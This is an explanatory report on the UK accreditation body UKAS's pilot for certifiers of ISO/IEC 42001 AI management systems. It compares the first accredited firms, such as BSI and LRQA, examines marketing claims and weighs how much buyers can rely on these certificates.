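UKAS and the participants have offered few specific lessons. UKAS calls the pilot a success, and its chief executive, Matt Gantley, commenting on BSI's accreditation, said it had "laid the foundations for a consistent and credible approach". Manuela Gazzard of BSI spoke of a shared commitment to ethical and safe AI. Neither described a problem in the assessments or a change UKAS made in response to one.

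No published evaluation of the pilot is known, nor is any annual report for 2026 that discusses it, so there is no public record of how many findings UKAS raised, how often it had to watch a second audit, or whether any applicant failed. This information would be a much better measure of the pilot's rigour than the number of firms that passed.

### Whether UKAS would notice a weak certifier

UKAS might still accredit a weak certifier. Calder knows when UKAS will watch an audit and can send its best auditors, and Merrow can prepare more carefully than usual. UKAS relies largely on Calder's own records for the audits it does not watch.

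UKAS also faced this criticism after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. UKAS had accredited the British Board of Agrément, which had certified the type of cladding panel used on the building. In its final report in September 2024, the public inquiry found that UKAS's assessments had not been rigorous enough and had relied too much on certifiers to be open about their failings. The Board certified products, but UKAS's assessments of AI certifiers also depend on documents, interviews and a sample of work, so they could fail in the same way.

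UKAS responded with Programme PACE, a set of reforms that followed its internal investigation into the fire and drew on what emerged at the inquiry. In its 2025 report, UKAS says that many parts of the programme are complete and that putting the lessons into practice remains a priority. Eleven evaluators from the European accreditation network spent a week at UKAS in November 2024 and, by UKAS's account, gave positive feedback on the programme. They found minor nonconformities in UKAS's work, which it has since addressed. The evaluation is somewhat reassuring, but UKAS cites no evidence that its assessors now catch failings they would once have missed. The evaluators also visited at about the time UKAS had planned to start the AI assessments, which was too early to judge how well it carried them out.

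Assessors are probably more likely to take too much on trust in a new field, because an assessor who knows little about machine learning can easily accept a confident explanation from someone who knows more. The contracted specialists were a sensible precaution. UKAS can also choose which audit files to read. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to keep client records for the current certification cycle and one more full cycle, so an assessor could pick a client that Calder had not expected to discuss and compare the time Calder's auditors spent there with the time the rules required.

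## The first accreditations, compared

### BSI

BSI was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which it announced on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). ITWeb ran the same release on 25 November as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). UKAS had assessed BSI "during and after" the pilot, so BSI's part in the pilot must have ended by mid-November.

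BSI Assurance UK, the BSI group's British certification company, holds the accreditation. BSI is also the UK's national standards body and represents the country at ISO, so the group helps write international standards and sells audits against them.

UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 17 April, formally records what BSI may do. It covers clients that develop, produce, provide or use AI systems. It cites ISO/IEC 42006 as well as ISO/IEC 17021-1, which means UKAS had accepted BSI under the newer standard by April. It is unclear whether UKAS had already done so by November. Milton Keynes is the only BSI office marked for this work, but BSI can issue the certificates in any country.

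Linda Moon, BSI's director of global quality and accreditation, said in the November release that the certification market was "becoming crowded" and that accreditation would strengthen confidence among regulators, partners and consumers. BSI was also seeking designation as a notified body under the EU's AI Act, which would let it assess AI products that need independent approval under European law. The UKAS accreditation does not cover that work.

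### The other six firms in the first tranche

UKAS has accredited at least four of the other six firms it named in September 2025. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) announced ISOQAR's accreditation on 9 March 2026. Natalie Walker, the firm's director of risk and compliance, said the pilot had let ISOQAR help develop the accreditation from an early stage. UKAS had told applicants that they would help shape how it applied ISO/IEC 17021-1 to AI. Their experience was useful in a new field, but their involvement meant that ISOQAR had a say in the approach UKAS then used to judge it.

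LRQA announced its accreditation on an undated page. The company sells training and gap analysis as well as certification. In a gap analysis, the certifier compares a client's arrangements with the standard and reports what is missing. LRQA can't advise the client on how to fill the gaps, because that would be consulting.

UKAS's schedule for LRQA, dated 13 November 2026, covers developers, providers and users but not producers. This could matter to Merrow, which calls itself a developer and provider but also fits Sensiba's definition of a producer. LRQA could presumably certify it in the first two roles, but before signing a contract, Merrow should ask which role the certificate would list and whether the accreditation covers it.

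The same schedule seems to contain two clerical errors. The summary gives the standard as ISO/IEC 42001:2025, although the detailed entry has the correct year, 2023. The entry also lists two LRQA procedures with the same titles and reference numbers as BSI's. Rival firms are unlikely to number their manuals identically, so UKAS probably copied the text from one schedule to the other. The errors do not cast doubt on LRQA's accreditation, but buyers are meant to rely on these documents.

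TUV UK and NQA also have the accreditation, but it is unclear when they received it. UKAS's schedule for TUV UK included ISO/IEC 42001, with all four roles, by 8 June 2026, and its schedule for NQA included the standard by 30 October.

Intertek did not yet have UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 on 25 March 2026, the date of its UKAS schedule, although UKAS had described it as nearing completion six months earlier. It may have gained accreditation since. Intertek had less reason to hurry than some of the other certifiers, because in July 2025 it had announced accreditation from JAS-ANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand (Intertek, 2025).

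Schellman, an American firm, is harder to trace. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman covers only information security, but it predates ISO/IEC 42001 and so doesn't show how the firm fared in the pilot. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited Schellman for the standard.

| Certification body | UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | Client roles covered | Other accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 |
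|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | Announced 17 November 2025 | Developer, producer, provider, user | RvA, Netherlands (by November 2025); ANAB, US (March 2026) |
| ISOQAR | Reported 9 March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| TUV UK | Date unknown; in place by 8 June 2026 | Developer, producer, provider, user | Unknown |
| NQA | Date unknown; in place by 30 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| LRQA | Date unknown; in place by 13 November 2026 | Developer, provider, user | Unknown |
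| Intertek | Not in place on 25 March 2026; later status unknown | Unknown | JAS-ANZ, Australia and New Zealand (July 2025) |
| Schellman | Unknown | Unknown | ANAB, US (September 2024) |

The schedules for BSI, LRQA and TUV UK define the scope for AI by the client's role, not its industry. For quality management, UKAS instead defines the scope by industry. TUV UK's quality management accreditation does not cover health care, and in education it covers only vocational secondary schooling, driving schools and adult training for the car industry. These limits don't apply to TUV UK's AI work, so it could certify a company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals.

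This is partly reasonable, because many questions about data, testing and oversight are similar in every industry. But an auditor who understands recruitment software may not recognise a dangerous omission in a hospital's impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to assemble a competent team for each audit, but a buyer cannot tell from the schedule how well it does so. The hospital group considering Merrow's certificate could ask whether anyone on the audit team had worked with recruitment software.

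### How many certifiers UKAS has accredited

By late 2026 UKAS had accredited at least five certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Its schedules confirm four, and the evidence for the fifth, ISOQAR, is the firm's own announcement. The number may be higher, because Intertek, Schellman or firms outside the first tranche could have gained accreditation without attracting much notice. UKAS directs buyers to the category listings on its website for the current names.

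All five came from the first tranche. UKAS never named the twelve organisations in the second tranche, so it is unclear whether any of them has succeeded. Some large certifiers still lack the accreditation. For example, UKAS's schedule for SGS UK, dated 13 November 2026, covers ten kinds of management system but not AI. SGS may never have applied, so this is not evidence that it failed.

### Whether BSI was first in the world

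BSI was not the first certifier in the world to gain accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman (2024) announced its accreditation from ANAB on 24 September 2024, almost fourteen months before BSI announced its accreditation from UKAS. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024) reported Schellman's accreditation the following week. Intertek's accreditation from JAS-ANZ came about three and a half months before BSI's from UKAS. BSI already had accreditation from the Dutch body, Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), when it announced the one from UKAS.

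The confusion comes partly from BSI calling itself the first body "in the world" accredited by UKAS. This is true for ISO/IEC 42001, but it only means that UKAS had not accredited anyone else for the standard. UKAS was more careful and announced that it had granted BSI "the first accreditation". BMTA turned this into "the world's first accreditation", which is wrong.

Schellman claimed only to be the first certifier accredited by ANAB. Its accreditation is the earliest in these announcements, but another country's accreditation body could have accredited a certifier sooner.

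BSI also made a narrower claim in November 2025, that it was the first certifier accredited by both UKAS and the Dutch body, RvA. This must be true if it was the first accredited by UKAS, since it already had RvA accreditation. BSI (2026) announced on 10 March that it had added ANAB accreditation and was the first in the world to have all three. That is plausible, because few firms had UKAS accreditation by then. But a firm's accreditations reflect where it does business more than how good its audits are, so a buyer should not read much into the claim.

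### Whether other countries accept the accreditation

The international recognition arrangement probably covers UKAS's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, because it covers management system certification in general. PECB states, in a standard description of UKAS, that certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies are recognised internationally under the arrangement. But neither PECB nor UKAS confirms in its announcements that the signatories have agreed to recognise one another's work on this standard. This is worth checking because the standard is so new.

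Schellman and BSI have both acted as though one accreditation were not enough. Schellman was pursuing accreditation from UKAS a year after ANAB had accredited it. BSI sought three accreditations, and said that ANAB's would give the American market confidence in its certificates. BSI would have gained little by adding ANAB's if American customers already gave UKAS's the same weight. There may be administrative reasons too, such as companies within a group each needing their own accreditation. Even so, if Merrow hopes to sell in Chicago as well as Leeds, it would be wise to ask its American customers which accreditation they want before it chooses a certifier.

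### BSI's "wild west"

BSI presented its accreditation as an answer to a problem in the market. Firms were racing to advertise AI audits, it wrote, "raising questions of a 'wild west' of unchecked or unaccredited providers". It followed this with figures from its own research, published the month before:

- 62% of business leaders expected to increase their investment in AI over the next twelve months
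- 59% saw AI as essential to their organisation's growth
- 26% said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001

These figures suggest that demand for certification may grow, although an organisation can align with the standard without paying for an audit. They do not measure the quality of audits. BSI did not say how many unaccredited firms were selling audits, how many certificates they had issued or how often they had approved a management system that should have failed. When BSI announced its ANAB accreditation four months later, it repeated the figures but dropped the phrase "wild west".

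BSI also had a commercial interest in the argument, because any buyer who became wary of unaccredited certificates was a potential customer. In November 2025 it was the only certifier that could offer audits under UKAS accreditation.

BSI's phrase also groups unaccredited firms with unchecked ones, though many unaccredited firms were respectable businesses waiting for accreditation. Intertek (2024) began offering certification to ISO/IEC 42001 in April 2024, fifteen months before JAS-ANZ accredited it. LRQA launched its service in June 2025, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification* (2025), before UKAS had accredited it. The pilot depended on firms doing certification work before they were accredited, so BSI presumably did the same.

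The worry is still reasonable. LRQA expects its AI, digital assurance and cybersecurity services to bring in a combined £200 million in revenue by 2030, and a market with that much money in it will attract weak firms as well as good ones. Buyers can't easily tell them apart, which was also DSIT's complaint about AI assurance in general. But this is an argument from incentives, and better evidence would come from having accredited and unaccredited certifiers audit the same companies and comparing their findings.

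### A certificate in practice

Even when a company publicises its certificate, it can be hard to find out who accredited the certifier. In July 2026, Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* reported that Dynascale, a local technology group, had gained certificates for both ISO/IEC 42001 and information security. Dynascale makes AI and workforce management software, a similar business to Merrow's. The certifier, the British Assessment Bureau, audited Dynascale against both standards together and found no nonconformities.

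Dynascale describes its credentials as accredited, but the article does not mention UKAS or any other accreditation body. The Bureau was not in the first tranche of the pilot. It could have been one of the unnamed twelve, or be accredited in another country, or be accredited for information security but not for AI. Its schedule of accreditation, if it has one, would show which of these is true.

A customer who reads only Dynascale's clean result also cannot tell whether the company is very well run or its auditors did not look hard enough.

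The article also reports that the group has extended its "certified practices" to all its recent products, including a compliance platform and a social media app. The auditors may not have examined those products, so a customer buying the compliance platform should check the certificate's scope.

### Accreditation for certifying people

UKAS accredited BSI to certify organisations' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. Its accreditation of PECB in August 2026 instead covers certifying people as competent to build such systems, as Lead Implementers, or to audit them, as Lead Auditors. UKAS assessed PECB against ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, so it looked at how PECB runs its certification schemes, not how it audits companies.

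Suppose Merrow hires a consultant with PECB's Lead Implementer certificate to set up its management system. The certificate is some evidence that the consultant knows the standard, but Merrow still has to pass an audit by a certifier such as BSI to become certified. A Lead Auditor could work on that audit, but could not personally issue an accredited certificate. The certifier would also have to check that the auditor met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006.

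At one point PECB describes the schemes as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", which is too broad. The certificates concern AI management systems, and a Lead Auditor is not necessarily able to test whether Merrow's ranking model is biased.

Certifying people raises its own question of impartiality, because PECB also delivers courses through more than 2,100 trainers, and a high pass rate would make those courses easier to sell. Leanie Du Toit, a director at UKAS, said the accreditation gives independent assurance that PECB runs its schemes competently, consistently and impartially. An employer comparing two candidates therefore has more reason to trust PECB's certificate than one from a training company that nobody has assessed, but should still ask what AI work each candidate has done.
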